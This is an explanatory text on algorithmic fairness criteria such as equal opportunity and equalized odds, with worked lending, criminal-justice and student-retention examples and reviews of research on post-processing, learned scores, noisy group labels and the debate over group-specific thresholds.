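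- Where the curve crosses zero, the average stays where it was (*stagnation*), and beyond that point the average score falls (*active harm*).

Equal opportunity can lead to any of these outcomes. In the earlier example with continuous scores, p was evenly spread in group 1 and had density 2(1 − p) in group 0. If the bank lends to everyone in group 0 above a threshold τ, the group's average score changes by 75(1 − τ)²(2τ − 1) points. The gain is largest at τ = 2/3, where 11% of the group gets loans, and falls to zero at τ = 1/2, where 25% of the group does.

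| Bank breaks even at | Rule | Group 0 with loans | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Maximum profit | 4.0% | +1.8 |
| 0.8 | Equal opportunity, groups equally large | 9.0% | +2.7 |
| 0.8 | Equal opportunity, group 0 very small | 16.4% | +2.3 |
| 0.7 | Maximum profit | 9.0% | +2.7 |
| 0.7 | Equal opportunity, groups equally large | 16.7% | +2.3 |
| 0.7 | Equal opportunity, group 0 very small | 25.7% | −0.3 |

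With a break-even point of 0.8, the bank is much stricter than the borrowers' interests require, and equal opportunity partly corrects this. At 0.7, the bank's interests nearly match the borrowers', so extra loans hurt most of the people who get them. Group size also matters because the bank hardly moves the threshold of a much larger group. It has to raise the small group's true positive rate to match the large group's, and Liu and colleagues prove that this can cause active harm.

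Equal opportunity can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose that 30% of people in the disadvantaged group have a 0.95 chance of repaying and the rest have a 0.05 chance, while 60% of the other group have a 0.9 chance and the rest have a 0.6 chance. A bank that breaks even at 0.8 lends to 30% of the disadvantaged group and 60% of the other. But the true positive rate is 89% in the disadvantaged group and 69% in the other, because almost everyone who would repay in the disadvantaged group is easy to recognise. If the groups are equally large, the bank loses least by equalizing the rates through a cut in the disadvantaged group's lending from 30% to 23%. Liu and colleagues attribute this effect to high inequality within the disadvantaged group. Demographic parity would leave that group's lending at 30% and cut the other group's to match.

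Neither criterion is always better for the group. If one group's score distribution is the same as the other's but shifted downwards, equal opportunity is the more cautious rule and can avoid harm that parity causes. Liu and colleagues also found cases where parity helps and equal opportunity harms.

They simulated the rules on the same 2003 credit scores as the 2016 case study, with black people as 18% of the population and white people as 82%. When a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank lends so much to black applicants under parity that their average score falls. Under equal opportunity, their average score changes by about as much as it does under profit maximisation. When a default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns, the bank lends so cautiously that neither criterion lowers their average score.

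The score distributions and default rates are real, but the gain of 75 and the loss of 150 are assumptions, and the results depend on them. The only effect of rejection that the model includes is the growing gap between groups that get loans and groups that don't. If the bank underestimates a group's creditworthiness, it lends too little to that group without a constraint, so adding one can help more.

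Thresholds remain the best form of rule in this model because, for any given number of loans in a group, lending to those with the highest scores is best for both the bank and the group's average score. Liu and colleagues suggest dropping the comparison between groups and choosing the threshold that raises the disadvantaged group's average score most, within a limit on the bank's lost profit. This requires a good estimate of how loans affect people, but a bank also needs that estimate to know whether equal opportunity helps.

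*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) studies a similar lending model but finds conditions under which no rule for selecting borrowers can reduce inequality without harming the advantaged group.

### What if people choose whether to qualify?

So far each person's Y was fixed before the decision. But people may study harder, save more or obey the law because they expect a decision that depends on it. Suppose that qualifying costs a person some effort and that acceptance is worth r. Qualifying changes a person's chance of acceptance from the FPR to the TPR, so it pays to qualify if

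cost of qualifying ≤ r · (TPR − FPR)

The base rate is the share of the group for whom this holds, so it now depends on the decision rule.

Lowering a group's threshold can therefore encourage or discourage effort. Suppose scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for unqualified people and 1 for qualified people. The difference between TPR and FPR is then 24 percentage points at a threshold of 1.5 and 38 points at 0.5. At −0.5 it falls back to 24, because the lender accepts most people whether or not they qualify. In a model of competition for places, *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (2025) finds that when each group has its own selection rate, the threshold for the disadvantaged group falls and its members make more effort on average.

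*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to criminal justice. A court convicts people (D=1) on noisy evidence of guilt (Y=1) and wants as little crime as possible. Groups differ in what their members gain from crime or could earn legally, but the distribution of evidence depends only on whether a person is guilty. Crime is lowest when the gap between TPR and FPR is as wide as possible, so the court should convict whenever the evidence would be more likely if the person were guilty than if they were innocent. This cut-off is the same for every group, so both error rates are equal across groups and the court satisfies equalized odds without being required to.

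The same rule sets different thresholds on the probability of guilt for groups with different crime rates. Evidence exactly at the cut-off is equally likely to come from guilty and innocent people, so the probability of guilt there is the group's crime rate. Jung and colleagues defend ignoring the crime rate because individuals can't control it, and punishing them for it does nothing to deter them. But in a group where 5% commit the crime, the rule leads the court to convict people who are 95% likely to be innocent. The court's only objective in the model is to reduce crime, so a wrongful conviction counts against the rule only if it weakens deterrence.

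For their result, Jung and colleagues assume that people respond rationally to the rule, that the court observes evidence at the same rate in every group, and that the evidence depends on behaviour alone. They can relax the second assumption, because if the police search groups at different rates, the best rule still equalizes error rates among the people searched. If the evidence is noisier for one group, the best rule still has one threshold per group, but the error rates generally differ. Forcing them to be equal can then raise crime.

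Penn (2025), in *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, proves that a decision maker who wants the most accurate rule needs only a single threshold, but may have to reward people below it. In her example, the best ordinary threshold, which rewards high scores, leads 81% of people to comply with a requirement and classifies 79% of people correctly. A rule that rewards only very low scores leads just 13% to comply but classifies about 80% correctly. By discouraging compliance, this rule makes people more alike and so easier to classify.

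*Classification in Equilibrium* (Penn and Patty, 2025) extends the result to any fixed values for the four combinations of behaviour and decision, with or without a cap on acceptances. Penn and Patty show that one group may face an ordinary threshold and another a reversed one, even though the decision maker has the same goal for both. They also give conditions on the four values that rule this out. If people can cheat by paying for a better score without complying, the best rule may need two cut-offs and reward only people who score between them, or only people who score outside them.

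For a lender, ordinary thresholds survive as long as nobody cheats. If π is the base rate, B the gain from a repaid loan and C the loss from a default, its profit per applicant is

B · π · TPR − C · (1 − π) · FPR

Equal opportunity fixes the TPR once the common rate is chosen. At a fixed TPR, a lower FPR means fewer loans to defaulters, and it also widens the gap between TPR and FPR, so more people qualify. Both effects raise profit, and lending to everyone above a threshold gives the lowest FPR, so group thresholds are still optimal under equal opportunity. The harmonic-mean formula no longer gives their values, though, because the lender also has to count the people who become qualified in response to the rule. Accuracy behaves differently because it also counts correct rejections, which are easier to make when few people qualify.

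### Can unequal stakes reconcile the criteria?

Equal error rates and equal PPV conflict when base rates differ, but a decision maker could try to equalize the base rates if they respond to incentives. Penn and Patty's later paper, *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, shows how to do this in the model above, with a separate value of acceptance r for each group. They call r the *stakes*, which could be the size of a fine or benefit, or the terms of a loan.

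The first step is post-processing. Suppose a cut-off on the score gives a true positive rate (TPR) of 70% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 30% in group X, and 60% and 40% in group Y, where scores are noisier. In X, the paper's formula accepts 79% of the people above the cut-off and 37.5% of those below it. In Y, it accepts everyone above the cut-off and one in six of those below it. Both groups end up with a TPR of 67% and an FPR of 50%.

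The second step adjusts the stakes until the same share of each group complies. The groups then have equal base rates as well as equal error rates, so their confusion matrices are identical and their PPV is equal too. By Theorem 1, this is possible for any two groups without discouraging compliance in either.

In the paper's three examples, costs of compliance are normally distributed, and a negative cost means that a person would comply even if nothing depended on it.

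| Mean and standard deviation of costs, X / Y | Compliance without incentives, X / Y | Stakes | Compliance in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 / 1 and 1 | 50% / 16% | Zero for X, positive for Y | 50% |
| 0 and 2 / 1 and 1 | 50% / 16% | Equal and positive | 84% |
| 0 and 2 / −1 and 1 | 50% / 84% | Equal and negative | 16% |

In the first example, compliance is harder for Y at every level, and only unequal stakes can make the base rates equal. With the error rates above, a favourable decision must be worth 6 units more to members of Y than to members of X, where one unit is the standard deviation of the costs. In the second, strong incentives bring both groups to the same high rate of compliance. In the third, equal stakes make the base rates equal only if the favourable decision becomes a penalty, which discourages compliance in both groups. Equal stakes, equal error rates, equal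 PPV and incentives that never discourage compliance can all hold together only if the same share of each group would comply at some cost cut-off of zero or more.

The construction proves that a solution exists, but the paper doesn't recommend it or present it as the best one. It is wasteful here, because the 2016 method could put both groups at a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%, which gives people a stronger reason to comply and reduces the required difference in stakes from 6 to 5. The 2016 approach to equalized odds also still has the right form for a lender with given stakes. At any common FPR, a higher TPR brings more repaid loans and leads more people to qualify, so the lender should choose a point on the upper edge of the region that all groups can reach.

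The inequality remains, because people who get the same decision now face different consequences. Whether this is an improvement depends on the case. Giving larger rewards to a group that finds it harder to comply resembles a means-tested benefit, but giving one group larger rewards for the same loan approval would mean offering that group better terms.

Another option is to lower the cost of qualifying. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (2024) shows, in a labour-market model, that if acquiring skills costs one group more, a hiring rule that ignores group membership can't lead both groups to acquire them equally. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) compares separate rules for each group with subsidies for the cost of qualifying. Separate rules give the best outcome if the institution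 has a rule that identifies qualified people perfectly. Otherwise, their effect on a group can depend on that group's starting point. Subsidies improve the disadvantaged group's long-run outcomes even without a perfect rule.

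## How well does it work with learned scores and uncertain group data?

A bank rarely knows an applicant's true success probability p, so it has to learn a score from past loans. It may also have wrong group labels or none. The 2016 paper's bound on the loss from an inexact score (Theorem 5.6) is loose and leaves out sampling error.

### When correcting afterwards fails

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed a case in which post-processing does no better than a coin toss. Srebro, a co-author of the 2016 paper, also worked on this one. Half of all applicants repay. Membership of group 1 agrees with repayment for a share 1 − ε of applicants, and a feature X agrees with it for a share 1 − 2ε. Among people with the same outcome, group and X are unrelated. With ε = 0.1, 1,000 applicants look like this:

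| Group | X | Repay | Default | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 360 | 10 | 97% |
| 1 | 0 | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 360 | 3% |

The most accurate yes-or-no rule accepts everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, and it is wrong for 10% of applicants. Its true positive rate (TPR) is 100% in group 1 and 0% in group 0. Post-processing uses only this decision and the group, so it can't distinguish between people in the same group. It can equalize both error rates only by accepting everyone with the same probability, which is wrong half the time. Yet a rule that ignores the group and accepts everyone with X=1 has a TPR of 80% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 20% in both groups, and is wrong for only 20% of applicants.

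The bank lost the information it needed when it turned four probabilities into a yes or a no. If it keeps the probabilities, a threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0 accepts exactly the applicants with X=1. A model trained on squared error learns such probabilities if it is flexible enough, but a model trained only to make few mistakes, or trained on the hinge loss that support vector machines use, may not.

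Their second example shows that a score can fail too. Suppose the model may use only one feature. Trained on squared error, it uses group membership, which is slightly more informative than X, and gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.9 and everyone in group 0 a score of 0.1. No thresholds can recover X from these scores. Real models are restricted too, because a bank with limited data can't fit an arbitrarily complex one. Woodworth and colleagues concluded that fairness has to be part of training.

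### What a limited sample can guarantee

Nobody can confirm from a sample that two rates are exactly equal in the population. Woodworth and colleagues therefore call a rule α-discriminatory if neither its TPR nor its FPR differs between the groups by more than α. The number of cases needed to check this grows with 1/α² and with the inverse of the share of cases in the rarest combination of group and outcome.

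In the mortgage pool of 8,000, the rarest combination is young workers who repay, with 200 people. If the bank measures a TPR of 70% among them, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many people. In the credit study by Kozodoi and colleagues, the 2016 method widened the gap on new applicants. Sampling error may help explain this, since the study's smallest data set had 1,000 people.

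Woodworth and colleagues proposed a procedure in two steps, each using half of the data:

1. Among all the rules the model can express, pick the most accurate one whose gaps on the first half are below a small tolerance.
2. Post-process that rule on the second half.

In the counterexample, the first step discards the rule that accepts all of group 1, because its gap is 100 points, and picks X instead. The second step then has little left to correct. Removing the remaining gap from an α-discriminatory rule raises the error rate by at most α (Lemma 4).

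The second step, post-processing, is useful even after fair training. A complex model can satisfy the constraint on its training data and still violate it on new people, and this problem gets worse as the model gets more complex. Post-processing adjusts only four probabilities, so it has little room to overfit. After both steps, the remaining violation doesn't depend on the model's complexity, and the error rate approaches that of the best fair rule the model can express.

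The first step is the obstacle in practice, because finding the most accurate rule under such a constraint is computationally intractable for almost any interesting class of models. Woodworth and colleagues suggested a weaker criterion, *equalized correlations*, which requires

Cov(R, A) · Var(Y) = Cov(R, Y) · Cov(Y, A)

Under this criterion, the score R may vary with the group A only to the extent explained by R's and A's links with the outcome Y. For linear scores trained on squared error, the criterion removes the conflict between the two approaches. The best fair score is then a simple correction of the best unconstrained score, and can be computed from that score and the group alone.

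### Eleven thousand models

Researchers later proposed many methods that build fairness into the data or the training, and often reported that these beat post-processing. Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested such claims on a large scale in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. Hardt is the first author of the 2016 paper and so has a stake in the answer, but the code and the results for every model are public.

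*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* identifies two flaws in earlier comparisons of post-processing with other fairness methods. Post-processing usually had to equalize the error rates exactly, while the other methods left some gap and so kept more accuracy. The methods also started from different models, so one could outperform post-processing just because its model produced better scores.

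*Unprocessing* deals with the second flaw. Suppose a fairness-trained model is 78% accurate with a gap of 5 points, and an ordinary model is 80% accurate with a gap of 30. Neither model is better on both measures. To unprocess the first model, one keeps its score and picks the group thresholds that maximize accuracy, whatever the gap. If that yields only 79%, the ordinary model has the better score. One can then post-process the ordinary model until its gap is also 5 points and compare the two directly.

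Cruz and Hardt combined four standard types of model with two methods that alter the training data and three that constrain the training. This gave 20 combinations, including the standard models on their own. They trained each one 50 times with different settings, for 1,000 models per data set. The five main data sets come from the 2018 American Community Survey and have 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each, with people divided into four racial groups. The tasks include predicting income, employment and health insurance. They repeated the exercise with only the two largest groups, and once on a survey of medical spending, for a total of 11,000 models in 11 scenarios.

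For each data set, they picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, without regard to fairness, and post-processed it to each gap size in one-point steps. The result matched or beat all 1,000 models at every gap, within 95% confidence intervals.

In the main experiment, all five selected models were gradient-boosted decision trees. Three of them used a fairness method, so these methods can help by producing a better score. Group thresholds could then make any remaining adjustment for fairness. One of the leading alternatives to group thresholds took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

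Cruz and Hardt think gradient boosting gets close enough to the true probabilities on data of this kind to avoid the 2017 counterexamples. That is plausible with over half a million rows of simple survey data. They didn't test images or text, and their post-processing was always given each person's group.

### How much does a small tolerance save?

Cruz and Hardt relaxed post-processing to allow a gap between groups' error rates, so that they could compare methods at the same gap. Each group gets its own point inside the convex hull of its ROC curve, and no two groups' points may differ by more than r in either true positive rate or false positive rate. Minimising the expected loss under these conditions is a linear program, which the error_parity package solves.

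The earlier example with yes-or-no decisions shows the effect. The old rule had a false positive rate of 0.10 and a true positive rate of 0.60 in group A, compared with 0.20 and 0.80 in group B.

| Largest gap allowed in either rate | Lowest mean error |
|---|---|
| 0.20 (the old rule) | 0.225 |
| 0.10 | 0.244 |
| 0.05 | 0.254 |
| 0 | 0.266 |

Closing the last five points of the gap raises error slightly more than closing the previous five. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove that the lowest achievable error is a convex function of the permitted gap whenever the gap is a linear function of the acceptance probabilities. Each further reduction in such a gap therefore raises error by at least as much as the previous reduction of the same size. Allowing a small gap can also make randomisation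 unnecessary. In an example that Cruz and Hardt plot, exact equality requires randomisation but a gap of 0.05 does not.

### One rule, three ways to reach it

Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed that group thresholds are optimal under exact fairness, but didn't give a formula for them. Zeng and colleagues derive the optimal rule for any permitted gap between groups. They use the mathematics for finding the most powerful statistical test at a given false-alarm rate, with accuracy in place of power and the permitted gap in place of the false-alarm rate. Their results also cover equalized odds, unequal costs of errors and decisions made without the group label.

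They then turn the formula into three algorithms, one for each stage of building a model. The example with continuous scores shows why all three can aim at the same rule. Equal opportunity there led to thresholds of 0.596 and 0.402, and the lender behaved as if a repaid loan earned 68 cents in group 1 and $1.48 in group 0. It could get the same decisions in any of these ways:

- *Resampling the data*: keep a random 68% of group 1's repaid loans, add copies of 48% of group 0's, and leave the defaults alone. Then train as usual, with the group as a feature, and use a single cut-off of 0.5.
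- *Changing the costs in training*: leave the data as they are, but give repaid loans a weight of 0.68 in group 1 and 1.48 in group 0.
- *Changing the thresholds*: estimate p without any constraint, then search for the two cut-offs.

Someone in group 1 with p = 0.596 has odds of repaying of about 1.48 to 1. Resampling changes these odds to 1 to 1, which is the cut-off. In tests on standard data sets, the three algorithms compared favourably with earlier methods of each type. A bank that buys its scores can use only the third algorithm.

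### Deciding without the group label

A lender may not know an applicant's group when it makes a decision, or the law may forbid using it. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, extend post-processing to this case with an algorithm called LinearPost. It uses one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the group from the person's other features.

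Under demographic parity, each person's threshold is an average of the group thresholds, weighted by the person's chance of belonging to each group. If the group thresholds are 0.60 and 0.40, an applicant with a 70% chance of belonging to the first group faces a threshold of 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.54. Equal opportunity and equalized odds need a model that predicts group and outcome jointly, because they compare people with the same outcome.

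LinearPost also handles more than two possible decisions. The algorithm takes each option's expected loss for a person, adds or subtracts an amount that depends on the person's likely groups, and picks the option with the lowest total. A linear program sets these amounts, and this step needs only people's features, not their outcomes or groups.

An inexact outcome model raises the expected loss by at most the model's average error, summed over the options. An inexact group model also raises the loss, most when the tolerance is tight, and can leave a gap larger than the tolerance allows. With a group-model error of 0.02, the bound on the extra loss is three times as high at a tolerance of 0.02 as at 0.10.

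The group model doesn't have to be exact, though. Xian and Zhao prove that the fairness constraint still holds if the model is *multicalibrated*, which here means that its predictions are right on average among all people with the same pair of outputs from the two models. They also cite a 2023 result by Globus-Harris and colleagues that post-processing does as well as fair training if the outcome score is multicalibrated with respect to the rules that fair training could have chosen. The one-feature score in the second counterexample from 2017 doesn't meet this condition, because it gives 0.9 to everybody in group 1, although only 69% of those with X=0 repay.

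Xian and Zhao tested LinearPost without the group label on four data sets. In one, the task is to predict which of 28 occupations matches a short biography, and equalized odds then requires more than 3,000 constraints. LinearPost had the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness among post-processing methods in most cases. Methods that build fairness into training could be more accurate, but mostly couldn't make the gaps as small. This qualifies the clear advantage that Cruz and Hardt found for post-processing, which depended on knowing the group.

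### Several criteria at once

Jiang and Dobriban's 2025 method optimises directly over each group's FPR and TPR, and can also handle constraints on positive predictive value (PPV) and false omission rate (FOR). For these constraints, it tries many targets shared across groups, solves a linear program for each, and keeps the best result. Baumann and colleagues also search over shared targets, but only for PPV.

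The results quantify the conflict between criteria. The next table covers income prediction with five racial groups, using American Community Survey data.

| Rule | Accuracy | TPR gap | FPR gap | PPV gap | FOR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 79% | 24 | 9 | 23 | 8 |
| LinearPost, equalized odds only | 78% | 6 | 6 | 33 | 14 |
| Jiang and Dobriban, all but FOR | 69% | 5 | 3 | 7 | 23 |

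Gaps are in percentage points, and the last rule also had to bring acceptance rates within five points of each other. Approximate equalized odds lowers accuracy by one point, and the further constraints lower it by another nine. A better algorithm wouldn't help much, since a rule tuned on the test data was also 69% accurate. In another run, Jiang and Dobriban limited the gaps in TPR, PPV and FOR to about ten points. Accuracy fell from 78% to 57%, and the FPR gap grew to 57 points.

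They report that the method intervenes on only 3% of people, but that figure counts only the random changes made after the group thresholds are in place. The thresholds themselves change many more decisions, which is how accuracy can fall by ten points.

### Wrong group labels

Group labels can be wrong, for example when someone guesses them from names or buys them from a third party. Awasthi and colleagues asked whether the 2016 method still helps when the labels are wrong in the data used to design the rule but right when the bank applies it.

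They prove that neither the TPR gap nor the FPR gap can grow if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same outcome and true group, errors in the group labels must be unrelated to the old decisions. Second, for each outcome, the shares of mislabelled people in the two groups must add up to no more than 100%, with neither group entirely mislabelled.

In the earlier example, the two groups have rates of (0.10, 0.60) and (0.20, 0.80). If a random 20% of the group labels in each group are wrong, each recorded group is a mixture of the two, with rates of (0.12, 0.64) and (0.18, 0.76). The measured TPR gap is then 12 points instead of the true 20, so the method corrects too little.

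| Labels used to design the rule | True TPR gap | True FPR gap | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (old rule) | 20 points | 10 points | 0.225 |
| 20% wrong | 7 points | 4 points | 0.251 |
| All correct | 0 | 0 | 0.266 |

The weaker correction also causes fewer errors. Awasthi and colleagues prove that this always happens when groups and outcomes are evenly balanced (as they are here), the old decisions are better than chance, and at most half of the labels are wrong at random. In their experiments, it usually happened in other cases too.

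If more than half of the labels in each group are wrong, the two groups are in effect swapped, and the method helps the group that was already ahead. The first condition is easier to violate without noticing. It plausibly holds if a bank guesses race from surnames and scores applicants on income, but it may fail if both the guess and the score use the applicant's postcode. Even a moderate violation can widen the gap.

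A bank that knows how often the group labels are wrong can do better. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) considers labels that are deliberately scrambled to protect privacy and stay scrambled when the rule is applied. The first step is to train a model that never uses the label, so that the true groups' error rates can be calculated from the scrambled ones. In the example, if 20% of labels are swapped, recorded TPRs of 64% and 76% must come from true rates of 60% and 80%. A modified version of the 2016 linear program then equalizes the true groups' rates.

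### Student records from Ontario

Many colleges buy software that predicts which new students will drop out, so that advisers can contact them early. The contracts usually bar a college from changing the model, so it can only adjust the model's outputs, which is called post-processing. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six post-processing methods on 168,550 records from a public college in Ontario. They couldn't experiment on the vendor's system, so they trained a similar model on the college's data and treated it as one they couldn't change. All results are for 42,138 students held back for testing.

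In this study, D=1 means that the system predicts success, so nobody contacts the student. The TPR is the share of successful students who get this prediction, and the FPR is the share of unsuccessful students who get it. The table shows the results of using each method to try to make the system fairer by gender.

| Method | Predictions changed | TPR, women / men | FPR, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
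| None (calibrated model) | – | 97% / 93% | 56% / 41% |
| GetFair (one tuned threshold for all) | 942 | 98% / 95% | 61% / 45% |
| Decoupled classifiers (a separate correction per group) | 0 | 97% / 93% | 56% / 41% |
| Reject option (changes borderline cases) | 1,688 | 94% / 89% | 50% / 34% |
| MBS (flips predictions with a high "bias score") | 4,842 | 99.8% / 99.5% | 84% / 73% |
| Bias mitigation (changes predictions that seem to depend on group) | 0 | 97% / 93% | 56% / 41% |
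| GBCP (predicts success for half of each group) | 14,329 | 59% / 64% | 12% / 12% |

MBS satisfies equal opportunity almost perfectly, but only by predicting success for nearly everybody, so it misses 84% of the women and 73% of the men who won't finish. McConvey and colleagues call this kind of result "fairness theatre", where the metric improves but the students are no better off. A bank that approves loans carelessly loses its own money, but here the errors harm the struggling students.

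The gap between women and men was already under five points, within the limit set for MBS. A third category, "unknown gender", probably caused so many decisions to change. It had 42 students in the test data, and its true positive rate of 67% corresponds to 12 of 18 successful students. The margin of error on that rate is about 22 points either way, so a method required to match it can change thousands of decisions to correct a difference that may be due to chance.

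Two methods widened the gap between domestic and international students. As implemented here, both treat the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students are the smaller group, but the system already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the share of unsuccessful international students whom the system missed rose from 56% to 77%. GBCP flags half of all students, but the college's advisers can contact only about 8% to 25%.

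The 2016 method was not among the six, but judging by the study's figures, it would probably have done better on gender. The reject option in effect raises the cut-off for both women and men from 0.5 to 0.6. If the college raised it for women only, the TPR would be 94% for women and 93% for men. The system would miss 50% of unsuccessful women instead of 56% and flag 16% of women instead of 12%, which the advisers could handle.

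Even so, equal opportunity in this coding protects successful students from needless attention. A college that wants struggling students to have the same chance of help would need to equalize the false positive rate, on which women would still be nine points worse off than men.

The exact rates come from a replica of the vendor's model at one college, and McConvey and colleagues don't expect them to generalize. The outcome measure is also crude, since it counts a transfer to another college as a failure.

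*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly mixed results for American patients who receive medication for opioid addiction. The models overestimated the chance that Black patients would stop treatment early. Reweighting the data, constraining the training and adjusting the thresholds narrowed some gaps, but often raised other groups' error rates or made the predictions worse overall.

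## Is it fair and lawful to set different thresholds for different groups?

Under group thresholds, two people with the same chance of repaying can get opposite answers. In the earlier example, an applicant with p = 0.5 gets a loan in group 0, where the threshold is 0.402, but not in group 1, where it is 0.596. Some critics think this is itself unfair, and anti-discrimination law often restricts it.

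### The case for one threshold

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel argue for a single threshold. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then treat equally risky people alike, whatever their group. A lender that does this doesn't engage in what economists call taste-based discrimination, where a decision maker gives up profit to avoid dealing with a group, because it rejects only applicants below its break-even point, whose loans would lose money on average.

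One threshold can also be best for each group separately if the costs and benefits of a decision fall mostly within the group. Corbett-Davies and Goel think this is often true of pretrial detention, because most victims of violent crime know the offender. They suppose that society would detain four people in Broward County to prevent one violent crime, which implies a cut-off of 25% risk. When release is the favourable decision, equal opportunity means detaining the same share of harmless defendants in each group. This would require cut-offs of about 31% for black defendants and 17% for white ones. (The paper prints these two figures the wrong way round, as its discussion makes clear.) The court would then detain white defendants whose risk doesn't justify it, and black neighbourhoods would bear most of the harm from the riskier defendants it releases.

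The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* uses diabetes testing as an example. American doctors are advised to test anyone with at least a 1.5% risk of diabetes, which covers 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Testing 75% of each group would require cut-offs of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for white Americans. Some Asian patients would then miss a test they need, and some white patients would get one they don't need. Nobody would gain, since there are enough tests for everyone.

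This argument is weaker for lending, where a bank's cut-off can be stricter than the borrowers' interests require. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, but they object to choosing those standards by equalizing error rates.

### Why error rates differ under one standard

Even when the estimate of p is perfectly accurate, using one cut-off for everybody usually produces different error rates in different groups, an effect called *infra-marginality*. Whether a lender applies the same standard to every group depends on how it treats people at the margin, close to the cut-off. Error rates also depend on people far from the cut-off, and groups differ in how many such people they have.

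It can happen even when the groups have the same average risk. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants each have a base rate of 50%, and the lender accepts everyone with p above 0.5:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of repaying | 500 people at 90%, 500 at 10% | 500 people at 70%, 500 at 30% |
| Loans | 500 | 500 |
| TPR | 450 / 500 = 90% | 350 / 500 = 70% |
| FPR | 50 / 500 = 10% | 150 / 500 = 30% |

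The lender applied the same standard to both groups and made the same number of loans in each, but it fails equal opportunity by 20 percentage points. If both kinds of error cost the same, the cheapest correction is to turn away about 111 people in group A who have a 90% chance of repaying, while still lending to everyone in group B who has a 70% chance.

Theorem 9 in the 2023 version shows more generally that, for almost every set of group risk distributions, no policy that maximises utility satisfies demographic parity or equal false positive rates. Swapping the positive and negative labels extends the result for false positive rates to equal opportunity.

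Error rates can also improve for bad reasons. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start charging black people with minor drug offences. The new defendants pose little risk of violence, so the court releases them. The false positive rate for black defendants falls because there are more harmless defendants but no more detentions, yet the policy has hurt black people. Corbett-Davies and Goel also blurred the risk estimates for black defendants in Broward County. The false positive rates of black and white defendants became equal only when the blurred scores were barely better than guessing.

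### Who should bear the uncertainty?

The gap in the table exists only because the lender knows less about group B. The lender's features separate good and bad risks well in group A but poorly in group B. As a result, the lender refuses loans to 150 people in group B who would have repaid, compared with 50 in group A. Those 150 people did not cause the lender's ignorance. Hardt and colleagues make this argument when they propose moving the burden of uncertainty to the decision maker. In their case study, FICO scores do predict default less well for minority groups than for white people.

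However, such gaps can come from different base rates as well as unequal information. In Broward County, the model ranks black and white defendants by risk about equally well. The chance that it puts a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender is 76% for black defendants and 75% for white ones. The false positive rates still differ widely, because 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants are rearrested for violence. Equal opportunity corrects for both causes without separating them, but the argument from uncertainty supports only part of that correction. The 111 people in group A also didn't cause the lender's ignorance.

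A single threshold also does not guarantee fair treatment if the score is coarse. Suppose a neighbourhood has 500 residents with a 90% chance of repaying and 500 with a 30% chance. A bank that wants to avoid the neighbourhood gives everyone there the neighbourhood's average score, 60%, and sets a single cut-off of 70% for the whole city. The score is calibrated, since 60% of those residents would repay, but the bank lends to none of them, including the 500 safe borrowers. Corbett-Davies and Goel use a similar example, which they compare to redlining, to show that calibration is a weak safeguard.

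Carelessness can have the same effect. The 2023 version shows this by adding errors to the recorded age and weight of Asian patients. The model's estimates then bunch around the average, and the share of Asian patients above the testing cut-off rises from 81% to 97%, though the scores remain calibrated. The remedy in both cases is to use all the available information, so anyone who argues for a single threshold needs a way to check that the decision maker has done so. Comparing true positive rates would expose the bank in the example, but it would also flag many scores that were built honestly.

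A single threshold can hold groups to different standards if the risk model leaves out group membership. Women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffend about 55% of the time and men with the same score about 65%, so one cut-off on the score is stricter for women. When a diabetes model leaves out race, a nominal cut-off of 1.5% risk corresponds to an actual risk of about 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients. Supporters of a single threshold may therefore want to use group membership to estimate risk, even though they oppose using it to set the threshold.

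### When the recorded outcome is biased

Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, and other recorded outcomes can also misrepresent what they are meant to measure. Corbett-Davies and Goel call the resulting error *label bias* and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

Label bias makes the estimated risk wrong for one group, which undermines a single threshold. It also undermines equal opportunity. Suppose a firm has 500 excellent employees in each of two groups, and managers rate 450 of them as excellent in the first group but only 300 in the second. A model that predicts the ratings perfectly promotes those 450 and 300 people. It passes equalized odds when measured against the ratings, because the true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups. But its true positive rates are 90% and 60% when measured against actual excellence.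 Checking for demographic parity would have revealed the problem.

Errors in the features are easier to deal with if the outcome is accurate. If police arrest black people more often for the same drug offences, a model that knows each defendant's race can learn to give past drug arrests less weight for black defendants. The model can't make this adjustment if the outcome is wrong, because it has nothing correct to learn from.

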